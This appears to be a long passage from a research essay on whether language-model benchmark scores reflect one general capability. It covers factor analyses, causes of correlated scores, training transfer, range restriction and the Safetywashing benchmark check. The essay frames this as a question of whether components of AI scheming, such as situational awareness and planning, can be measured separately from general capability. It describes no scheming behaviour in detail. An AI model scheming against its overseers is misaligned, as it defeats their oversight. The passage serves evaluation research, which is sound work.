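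The same effect helps to explain why two analyses from one organisation differ. An average correlation of 0.73 would normally imply a first component that explains about 75% of the variance, but the other analysis found half. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way.

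Most people do very well on the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many language models show the opposite pattern. Once people are added to the sample, no single score can rank people and models correctly on both tests. One extension of Epoch's index therefore treats nine levels of human performance as extra test-takers and uses four dimensions: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark have scores, and repeated runs produced different dimensions until the modellers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. The four dimensions are therefore a plausible description of the scores, but they depend on those assumptions as well as the data.

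### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in language models rose and then fell. His main dataset covers 19 models on five benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The first component accounts for 90% of the variance. To look for changes over time, he drops GPQA Diamond, which gives him 22 models with complete scores, and divides them into four periods.

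The table gives his results. The last column corrects the second eigenvalue, for a reason explained below.

| Period | Models | First component's share | Second eigenvalue, as reported | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
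| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Krakauer connects the fall to 64% with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. He thinks the second eigenvalue of 1.88 suggests that a second factor has appeared, but says four models are too few to confirm it.

The reported eigenvalues can't be right. The eigenvalues for four standardised tests must add up to 4, but 64% of 4 is 2.56, and adding 1.88 gives 4.44. The error arises because he divides by the number of models, *n*, when standardising the scores, but by *n* − 1 when calculating the correlations. This makes every eigenvalue too large by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1), an excess of 14% for eight models and a third for four. The percentages are unaffected.

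The corrected value of 1.41 is still above 1, but this means very little with four models. The models' distances from their average must add up to zero, so four models can produce at most three components. The three eigenvalues add up to 4 and so average 1.33, which means the second could easily exceed 1 even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. By my calculation, unrelated benchmarks would look correlated in a sample this small, because the average squared correlation between unrelated tests is 1/(*n* − 1), or a third, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.58, positive or negative. The first component would typically take around 60% of the variance, so a share of 64% is not evidence for or against a general factor.

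The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on more models. With GPQA Diamond included, it is slightly larger, from 92% to 77%. Krakauer argues that this fall is real, because years of general progress can't explain correlations among models released within a few months of each other. He also gets 77% when he removes the trend over time from all 19 models. But seven or eight models is a small sample. The average correlation in the later period was 0.73, and a single correlation of that size among seven models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96. Averaging over six pairs of benchmarks reduces the uncertainty only somewhat, because every pair uses the same seven models.

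The models' abilities may also have been less widely spread in the later period. The earlier period includes both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models. Average scores rose from 59% in the earlier period to 80% in the later one, which left less room for models to differ. In the top-half example, a narrower spread cut the first component's share by 19 percentage points without any specialisation, more than the fall that Krakauer found.

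He also reports that the general component changed direction when DeepSeek V3 joined the sample, and calls this "The Great Rotation". The change was 6.4 degrees, a cosine of 0.994, so the weights before and after were nearly identical. The general factor was still clearly present in later results. The 79.4% in *One Capability or Many* comes from frontier models in 2026, well after reasoning models appeared, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. That paper used different tests, so the figure can't show whether the general factor has become somewhat weaker.

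### What remains after removing the general factor

The residuals may be the more useful part of Krakauer's analysis. MATH and GPQA Diamond form one group, which he calls reasoning, with a residual correlation of +0.59. GSM8K and HumanEval form another, which he calls execution, at +0.53. Residual correlations between tests in different groups are strongly negative, reaching −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. MMLU belongs to neither group.

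The two groups also differ in difficulty, which might explain the negative correlations more simply than the trade-offs he infers. A benchmark score usually rises along an S-shaped curve as models improve. For example, a weak, a middling and a strong model might score 30, 90 and 95 on each of two easy tests and 5, 10 and 70 on each of two hard ones. The models come in the same order on every test, so one ability is enough to explain the results. But the middling model scores above a straight-line prediction on both easy tests and below it on both hard ones, so the easy tests would appear to form one group and the hard tests another.

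Using ranks instead of scores would remove this effect. In *One Capability or Many*, using ranks increased the first component's share, and so did a transformation that straightens S-shaped curves, as expected if some of the apparent extra dimensions came from the shape of the curves. This doesn't prove that the same happened in Krakauer's data, and his groups appear to be partly real and partly dependent on the sample. The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond stayed strongly negative from one period to the next (−0.74 and −0.77), while the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from +0.92 to +0.13.

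Residuals can also reflect real strengths and weaknesses that don't group into a second factor. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) analysed 14 models on 950 metrics and found that the first component accounted for 80% of the variance, compared with 9% in shuffled data. The typical error left after fitting one dimension was 0.082, about three times the measurement error of 0.027. Most of this error was therefore not noise, but it was spread over many small components.

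Epoch AI found that its benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with its general score, the Capabilities Index. The lowest correlation was 0.46, even though every one of those benchmarks helps to determine the index. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160.

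### The abilities missing from the tests

None of the studies in the table separately tested situational awareness or strategic reasoning. Planning came closest to being included, through agentic benchmarks in Epoch AI's data. These include the Factorio Learning Environment, based on a video game about building factories, and The Agent Company, which simulates office work. Both require planning, but also programming, tool use and recovering from mistakes.

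Neither benchmark is among the twelve with the largest weights on the general component, but both have large weights on the second one. The tests closest to planning may therefore follow general capability less closely than science or programming tests do. This evidence is weak because the second component was borderline and many scores were filled in. The successful predictions by Ruan and colleagues are evidence against this, since ordinary benchmarks were enough to forecast GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks.

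A large first component doesn't show whether an untested ability is related to the general factor. If someone added a sixth test to Krakauer's five that correlated with none of them, the first eigenvalue would still be 4.50, and the first component would still account for 75% of the variance. The new test would have an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so the eigenvalue-above-1 rule would keep only the general factor. If that test measured situational awareness, the analysis would show a strong general factor unrelated to situational awareness.

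## Why benchmark scores rise together

The cause of the general factor determines whether an untested ability such as situational awareness follows it. Possible causes include a single underlying ability, model size, release date, mental processes that different tests share, skills that strengthen one another, similar training data, and developers working on all skills at once. All of these are consistent with the correlations between benchmark scores, but they would lead to different results when a developer trains a model on one skill and changes nothing else.

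### One ability, or many that developers pay for

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could explain its general component. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve that one ability, and doing so raises scores on all the tasks. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve them all and the scores still rise together.

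Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds because they measure how good a model is, not what its developer did to make it good. The earlier example, in which five unrelated skills all depended on the developer's budget, described a contingent world.

The history of AI has examples of each. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word in largely unselected web text, and they overtook specialised systems at one language task after another. Epoch AI sees the high scores of Claude models on its second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't also make them exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training environments for particular industries, which would be odd if one ability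 covered them all. But Epoch AI points out that training in those environments might still improve other skills.

Developers have a reason to work on many benchmarks at once, because customers and journalists compare models by their scores. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats this competition as a game in which each developer can train specifically for the tests. It proves that under current benchmarks the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the developers choose, at least one could do better by changing only its own.

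The deep world is an extreme version of the single-ability explanation. In the factor models described earlier, each test score also has a part specific to that test, and training on one skill might raise only that part. So if training on one skill didn't improve others, that would be evidence against the deep world but not against every kind of general ability. If training does raise the general ability by one standard deviation, a test with a loading of 0.9 should rise by 0.9 standard deviations and a test with a loading of 0.6 by 0.6, whatever the developer trained on.

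Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has trained on, then checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias a researcher's choice of unusual tests.

### Model scale

Larger models do better at most tasks, and Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for parameter count. The evidence comes from the scores of 4,395 openly available models, with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, ranging from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and parameter count explained 47%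 of the differences between models on that factor.

Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, keeps the equation **x** = **Lf** + **e** from the ordinary factor model and adds a second one for the capabilities themselves:

**f** = **w** log *n* + **u**.

Here *n* is the number of parameters, **w** is how strongly size affects each capability, and **u** is the part of each capability that size doesn't explain. Because of the logarithm, every doubling in size adds the same amount to a given capability. Size affects the capabilities, which produce the test scores, with some error.

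Kearns also straightens the S-shaped relationship between ability and score by replacing each score *s* with log((*s* − *c*)/(1 − *s*)), where *c* is the score from pure guessing. On a task with two options, *c* is 0.5, so an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for twice as much as one from 75% to 80%.

The structured model has no dominant factor. Its three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first loads most heavily on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as spotting sarcasm and judging causes, and the third on tasks that require tracking changes over several steps. Kearns concludes that model size created the appearance of a general factor.

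That conclusion is too strong, because an ordinary factor analysis of the straightened scores gives almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) without any information about model size. Straightening the scores, rather than using information about size, broke up the dominant factor. The new factors can also correlate with each other, and all three rise with model size, so a general factor could still underlie them.

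The evidence that the structured model fits better is mixed too. It does better on AIC and BIC, which reward a model for making the data likely and penalise it for complexity, but slightly worse on measures of how closely a model reproduces the correlations. Some improvement in AIC and BIC is to be expected if size helps to predict scores at all.

Kearns then tested prediction by leaving out each task in turn, estimating the models' capabilities from the other 18, and using those estimates to predict the highest fifth of scores on the missing task. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use. The structured model had lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of the average improvement came from a single task.

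Parameter count alone did much worse than either method, with an average error of 3.56, so the scores on the other tasks must contain useful information that parameter count lacks. Removing the effect of size from each task's scores lowered the average rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Both results suggest that parameter count explains part of the general factor, but far from all of it.

Parameter count is also a crude measure of scale. Two models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of text, so some of the remaining 0.48 may still come from scale. However it is measured, scale affects scores indirectly, and it could do so through one ability or many. A larger model trained in the same way should be better at everything, but training an existing model on one skill doesn't make it larger, so scale gives no reason to expect its other skills to improve.

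### Release date

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can create a correlation between unrelated skills. Suppose two skills are uncorrelated within each of two equally large generations of models, and each skill has a standard deviation of 1 within each generation. If the second generation's average is 3 higher on both skills, the correlation across all the models is about 0.69.

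When an analyst pools the generations, the overall average is halfway between them, 1.5 from each. This adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of each skill, making it 3.25. It also adds 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to the *covariance*, the average product of the models' distances from the two averages, which was 0 within each generation. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

2.25/3.25 ≈ 0.69.

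With five such skills, the first component would account for 75% of the variance, more than the 66% in Ilić and Gignac's study, but within a single generation there would be no general factor.

Krakauer tested how much of the general factor comes from newer models scoring higher across benchmarks. For each of his five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to the models' scores by release date. The slopes ranged from 9 points a year for MMLU to 34 for MATH, and release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores. He then repeated the analysis using only each model's distance above or below the line.

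Removing the trend lowered the first component from 90% to 77% of the variance. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71, and the component was still much larger than chance would produce. In the two-generation example, the same correction would have reduced the correlation to zero. Release date therefore inflates the general factor in Krakauer's data but can't fully explain it.

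Krakauer's division of the factor into a genuine 77% and an inflated remainder isn't clean. Some of the 77% could come from scale, because developers often release a large model and a small one in the same month, and the small one will tend to fall below the trend line on every benchmark. The correction can also remove too much. If there is a general ability and it has improved over the years, that improvement is part of the trend that Krakauer took out.

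A model's release date is a proxy for whatever had improved by then, such as chips, data and training methods. If benchmark scores correlate only because of this shared progress, training a model on one skill should not change its other skills.

### Overlapping processes

Psychologists have several explanations for why mental abilities correlate. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) reviews the main ones, including the *sampling theory* that Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916. On this theory, each test draws on a sample of the mind's many basic processes, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

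Suppose there are 100 unrelated processes, each with variance 1, and a test score is the sum of the 70 processes the test uses. If each test draws its 70 processes at random, two tests will share 49 on average. Each test has a variance of 70 and the covariance between them is 49, so they correlate at 49/70 = 0.7. Five such tests would give the same results as the example in the section on general factors, even though no single ability determines all the scores.

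*Process overlap theory*, which Kovacs and Conway published in 2016, distinguishes general executive processes used in many kinds of test from processes specific to one area. The psychologists Jensen and Eysenck objected to the sampling approach because some very narrow tests correlate strongly with the general factor, even though they should involve few processes. They also pointed out that brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and leaves the rest intact. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these observations are reliable.

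Language model benchmarks draw on some of the same processes. Almost all require a model to understand a question, follow instructions about the answer's format, and keep track of intermediate results. In Kearns's data, the strongest correlation (0.93) is between two tasks that involve looking up properties of items in a list, while the correlation between a task about sports and a puzzle about who is telling the truth is only 0.11. Overlapping processes would produce this pattern, but so would a general factor with smaller group factors beneath it.

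If this explanation is right, training on one skill should improve another to the extent that the two share processes. In the example with 100 processes, training that improves all 70 processes in one test by the same amount would raise the score on another test 70% as much, and would not change the score on a test that shared none of them.

### Skills that help each other grow

In van der Maas's theory of *mutualism*, abilities start out independent and become correlated because progress in one helps the others to develop. A larger vocabulary, for example, makes it easier to follow an argument, and following arguments teaches new words. The mathematics comes from models of ecosystems in which species benefit each other:

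d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ.

The left side is the rate at which skill *i* grows. *x*ᵢ is its current level, *a*ᵢ is its growth rate, and *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. *M*ᵢⱼ is how much skill *j* helps it, and the sum covers all the other skills. Growth stops when

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ.

Each skill therefore ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from every skill that helps it. If two skills have unrelated limits that are equally variable, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.3, their correlation is 2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55. Raising the first skill's limit by 1 raises that skill by 1.10 and the second by 0.33, which is 30% as much.

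When there are more skills, weaker links between them are enough to produce strong correlations. With five skills, a link strength of about 0.17 between each pair produces correlations of 0.7. If a developer then raised the limit of one skill, each of the other four would gain about a third as much as that skill did. A strong general factor can therefore exist even when transfer between skills is fairly modest.

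Van der Maas and colleagues showed that mutualism with equal links between abilities predicts exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. But the links don't have to be equal. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* adds that many pairs of abilities may have no direct link, and that some links may run in only one direction.

Researchers have to follow people over time to tell the two theories apart. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* used data on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who scored higher in either vocabulary or reasoning made greater gains in the other. A mutualism model explained these changes better than a general-factor model. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young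 Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8.

Nobody in these studies trained one skill to test its effect on the other, so something else may have caused both gains. The studies are also not direct evidence about language models. Equivalent evidence would come from tracking many models through training to see whether those ahead in reading, for example, later learn mathematics faster. If they do, a developer who trained one skill early could expect other skills to improve during later general training, even if a test right after the early training showed no change in them.

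### Shared training data

Krakauer points out that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which could make the scores correlate without any shared mechanism. If web text contains history, chemistry and programming in roughly fixed proportions, a model that has learned more from it will know more about all three. But the overlap can't be the whole cause, because text that all the models share can't explain why some score higher than others. Something else has to vary, such as model size or the amount of training.

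Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) showed in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that differences in training data weaken the correlation between benchmark scores. To give every model the same preparation, they trained each of 61 models separately on the practice questions for each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 new versions to test.

With this preparation, two benchmarks typically agreed about which model was better for 88% of pairs of models, up from 76% without it. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%. Some of the apparent diversity in the models' abilities therefore came from how much practice they had already had for particular tests. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that rankings became more consistent across related benchmarks even with a method that needed no practice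 questions.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the 86% as a single "potential" that determines how well a model can do once it has prepared. They also measured how well the models predicted text published in 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. Among models without instruction tuning, those that predicted this text best before preparation usually scored highest on the benchmarks afterward. General skill at predicting text is therefore a plausible candidate for the potential. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and their scores on the first component rose with the amount of computation used to train them, so the potential may just be scale.

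The same experiment shows that practice data can improve one skill enough to change how models rank, because some models have more to gain from it than others. Developers can also select data for particular tasks much earlier, during pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to score documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keep only the top 10%. If shared data links the skills, adding data for one should improve the others only where the new documents are also useful for them.

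### What happened when researchers trained one skill

Reinforcement learning comes closest to an experiment that would distinguish between these explanations. A developer gives a model problems in one area, rewards correct answers, and then tests it in other areas. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that skills often improve together, but unevenly.

*REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on one category of problem and tested them on others. Training on algorithmic problems improved results by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. Training on logic improved results by 9.1% on problems about graphs (networks of points and lines) and 13.3% on a category called cognition. Some of the early progress came from learning the required answer format, which would help on almost any automatically graded test.

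*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training a model in one domain can raise or lower its scores in others. A base model trained only on puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie scored 68.4% on 500 competition mathematics problems, close to the 69.0% scored by the instruction-tuned version of the same model without puzzle training. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the puzzle-trained model scored 20% and the instruction-tuned one 13.3%, a difference of two questions out of 30. But training on a single set of puzzles often lowered programming scores, and training on programming had mixed effects in other domains.

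*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small base model from Alibaba's Qwen family improved quickly at mathematics whether it trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The paper describes this as activating the model's mathematical ability, which seems right because a few rounds of logic puzzles can't teach much mathematics. The model had probably learned the mathematics from its original training data, and the puzzles taught it to work through a problem and give a clear answer. Such improvements show that skills share habits of answering, but not necessarily that they share an underlying ability. The paper also reports that transfer was stronger in some directions than in others and depended on the order of training.

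These results fit neither of Epoch AI's two worlds exactly. Puzzle training improved mathematics, which should not happen in the contingent world, but it also made programming worse, which should not happen in the deep world. Overlapping processes fit the pattern best, since mathematics and logic puzzles both benefit from careful step-by-step reasoning, but one-way links between skills would fit it too. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of skills. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) notes that this kind of research mostly trains and tests models in areas where a program can check the answers. These include mathematics and many planning problems, but not judging how a human overseer would react.

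More than one of these explanations may be true, and scale and release date almost certainly contribute. The table shows what each explanation would predict if it alone were true.

| Explanation | Why scores rise together | Effect on other skills of training only one |
|---|---|---|
| A single ability | Every test measures the same ability | All rise in line with their loadings, if the training raises the ability itself |
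| Model scale | Larger models are better at everything | None, because the model is no larger |
| Release date | Newer models are better at everything | None |
| Overlapping processes | Different tests use some of the same processes | Skills rise according to how many of the trained processes they use |
| Mutualism | Progress in one skill helps others to develop | Linked skills rise by less than the trained one, perhaps only after further training |
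| Shared training data | Models learn many subjects from similar text | Skills rise only if the new data is also useful for them |
| Developers investing in everything | Developers work on every skill at the same time | None, until the developer works on them too |

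## What "separable" means and how to test it

Training a model on logic puzzles can improve its mathematics and worsen its programming, yet models that are good at mathematics are usually good at programming too. Whether the two abilities are separable therefore depends on what "separable" means. A component of scheming is *statistically* separable from general capability if models with the same general score differ on the component by more than measurement error. It is separable *by training* if a developer can raise or lower it without a comparable change in general capability. It is separable *in time* if successive models reach its capability threshold earlier or later than another threshold. The same definitions apply when comparing two components with each other.

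Any one of these can be true when the other two are false. Suppose the choice of pretraining text makes some models better at planning than at recognising tests, and others the reverse. Models with equal general scores would then differ in which ability is stronger, so the two abilities are statistically separable. But every later training method might still raise both together, and one large jump in general capability might take a model past both thresholds.

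Two unrelated skills can rise together because developers spend on both, as in the earlier budget example. If both skills follow the budget closely enough, their scores correlate almost perfectly and cross their thresholds in the same model. The skills are then separable only by training, because a developer could still train one of them alone.

Planning and situational awareness can be separated in time even if a single ability determines both. In that case, no model would deviate from the usual relationship between the two, and no training could change one without changing the other. But if the planning threshold corresponds to a lower level of that ability, models will reach it first, perhaps years earlier.

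Most of the evidence is statistical, because anyone can correlate published scores. Evidence about training and time is more useful to a developer deciding whether to test a new model for situational awareness.

### Differences between models and changes within one

A correlation describes differences between models that vary in size, data and training, while a training experiment measures how one model changes. If a component correlates at 0.85 with general capability, we can reasonably expect a new model made in the usual way, and one standard deviation above average in general capability, to be about 0.85 standard deviations above average on the component. But training an existing model on extra mathematics problems might raise its general score without raising the component, because the models in the sample didn't come to differ in that way.

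A real example comes from research on calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared two measures of calibration in *Safetywashing*. One is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared gap between a model's confidence in its answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Across language models, better Brier scores went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.955.

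Yet a developer can easily change a model's Brier score without changing its accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time and always claims to be 99% sure, its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.99², or about 0.29. Lowering the stated confidence to 70% improves the score to 0.21 without changing any answers. The Brier score still correlates with accuracy across models because it combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. The other measure that Ren and colleagues tried, root mean squared calibration error, leaves out the second term, and its correlation with accuracy is only 0.201.

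Dangerous knowledge may be a similar case. The WMDP benchmark tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that would help someone planning an attack, and more capable models score higher on it. Researchers also use it to evaluate *unlearning*, which tries to remove such knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. The correlation between general capability and WMDP scores across models is no reason to think that unlearning must fail.

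The opposite mistake is also possible. Two abilities that are uncorrelated across models can rise together in training if, for example, the training teaches the model an answer format that the tests of both abilities use.

### Samples of similar models

Suppose a component has a loading of 0.85 on general capability in a varied set of models, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The component is then 0.85 times general capability plus a remainder, whose variance is 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775. Now keep only models of similar general capability, so that its standard deviation is 0.3 instead of 1. General capability contributes 0.85² × 0.3² ≈ 0.065 to the variance of the component, and the remainder still contributes 0.2775. The correlation is now

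0.85 × 0.3/√(0.065 + 0.2775) ≈ 0.44.

As in the earlier example of keeping only the top half of the models, the abilities haven't changed. A given difference in general capability still goes with the same difference in the component, and the remainder still has a standard deviation of about 0.53. But general capability accounts for 19% of the variance in the component among the similar models, compared with 72% in the varied set. An analyst might therefore conclude that the component was largely separate from general capability after seeing only the similar models, or that it hardly differed from general capability after seeing only the varied set.

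Psychologists call this *range restriction* and know it best from entrance exams. A university has degree results only for the applicants it admitted, so an exam that sorted all the applicants well can look like a poor predictor. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called judging an exam this way a "time-honoured fallacy". *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) ran simulations that kept only the most successful students, and found that selecting on the outcome has a similar effect. A study of models that had already passed a threshold for situational awareness would have the same problem.

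*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives an example from language models, where raw accuracy on one benchmark correlated with estimated capability at only 0.21 within a narrow band of ability.

Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give a formula by the psychologist Robert Thorndike that works backwards from the narrow sample to the wide one:

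ρ = (*S*/*s*)*r*/√(1 + *r*²(*S*²/*s*² − 1)).

Here *r* is the correlation in the narrow sample, and *s* and *S* are the standard deviations of general capability in the narrow and wide samples. Entering *r* = 0.44 and *S*/*s* = 1/0.3 gives back 0.85. The formula assumes a linear relationship with equal scatter at every level of general capability. Benchmarks on which the best models score close to 100% break both assumptions.

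The formula also needs a value for *S*, which researchers often have to guess. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* warns about such guesses in studies of employees, where the right comparison group is everyone who applied for the job. If an analyst assumed the narrow sample had 0.5 of the original spread when it actually had 0.3, the formula would give 0.70 instead of 0.85.

For language models, even the right comparison group is unclear. Kearns doubts that models form a "population" the way people do, partly because companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and partly because the models on the market change so quickly. A study of the components should therefore report the size of the remainder as well as the correlation. In the example above, the remainder is 0.53 in both samples, and a developer can use it to estimate how far off a prediction is likely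 to be.

### Unreliable tests

Measurement error also makes abilities look more separate than they are. If the errors in two tests are unrelated, the correlation between the scores equals the correlation between the abilities multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, that square root is about 0.75. Even two tests of exactly the same ability would correlate at only 0.75. If the observed correlation is 0.6, the correlation between the abilities is therefore about

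0.6/√(0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.80.

The abilities share 64% of their variance, although the scores share only 36%. Spearman's calculation for Latin and French, described earlier, has the same form.

Reliability depends on the sample too. An error of two points matters little when scores run from 10 to 90, but a lot when they all lie between 60 and 70. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* uses a formula for this that can be rearranged as

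*r* = 1 − (1 − *R*)/*u*²,

where *R* is the reliability in the wide sample, *r* is the reliability in the narrow one and *u* is the ratio of the test's standard deviation in the narrow sample to that in the wide one. In the example of similar models, the spread of the component fell to about 0.585 of its original value. A test with a reliability of 0.9 in the varied set would have a reliability of only 0.71 among the similar models. Anyone correcting a correlation for error therefore needs the reliability in the sample being studied, not the figure from the paper that introduced the test.

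The correction is inaccurate if the two tests' measurement errors are correlated. For example, some models are bad at following an instruction such as "reply with a single letter", and they lose marks for it on every multiple-choice test. This raises the correlation between two such tests for a reason unrelated to the abilities they are meant to measure, and dividing by the reliabilities inflates it further.

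### Discriminant validity

A test has *discriminant validity* if there is evidence that it measures something existing tests don't. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. If their scores correlate no more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz, there is little reason to say they measure mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

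Different tests of the same ability must agree with each other, which psychologists call *convergent validity*. A low correlation with tests of other abilities isn't enough, because a test that produced random numbers would also have one. A new test of situational awareness should therefore correlate strongly with other tests of situational awareness, and less strongly with tests of planning or science.

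In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring every ability by every method, to see whether scores agreed because of the ability or the method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It couldn't distinguish reasoning from knowledge, because a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often correlated as strongly as two benchmarks of the same kind.

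They checked this on the answers to individual questions by comparing a statistical model that gave each language model one ability for a pair of benchmarks with one that gave it a separate ability for each. They measured each statistical model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Using two abilities improved AUC by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, which is no more than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The improvement was 0.062 when benchmarks of refusing harmful requests were paired with benchmarks of refusing harmless ones, so the method can detect a difference where there is one.

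Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't first remove the general factor. Reasoning and knowledge might still differ in what remains after removing it, as planning and situational awareness did in the earlier four-test example.

Desai and colleagues found that the correlation between two benchmarks depended more on whether they shared a format than on whether they shared a subject. The benchmarks tested reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and the formats were multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, and free answers marked by another language model. A shared format had a weight of 0.275 in predicting the correlations, and a shared subject had 0.138. When they grouped the formats only by whether a language model did the marking, the weight for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of subject disappeared.

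Situational awareness and planning could look separate only because their tests use different formats, for example if all the situational awareness tests were multiple choice and all the planning tests had free-form answers graded by a language model. A benchmark also may not mainly measure the ability or trait it is named for. Developers report accuracy on the BBQ benchmark as a measure of social bias, but Desai and colleagues found that it correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias.

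### The Safetywashing procedure

In 2024 Ren and colleagues introduced a simple way to check a new test against general capability. They were concerned about "safetywashing", their word for presenting general capability gains as safety progress. They collected scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks for 27 base models and 26 chat models, standardised the scores and calculated the first principal component, which accounted for 78.3% of the variance among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. Each model's position on that component was its general capability score. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer.

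The table gives some of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes similar decisions across demographic groups | 0.33 |
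| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the twelve capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.143. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low and concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capability.

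The average of 0.675 is too lenient a standard for this purpose, because it describes pairs of single benchmarks, while the correlations in the table are with a combination of twelve. A new test usually correlates more strongly with such a total than with its parts. Suppose a thirteenth benchmark correlated at exactly 0.675 with each of the twelve. Its correlation with their equally weighted sum would be

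12 × 0.675/√(12 + 132 × 0.675) ≈ 0.81.

By that standard, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench behave like ordinary capability benchmarks, but Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.62, does not. It shares about 38% of its variance in ranks with general capability, and the rest could reflect something else as well as error.

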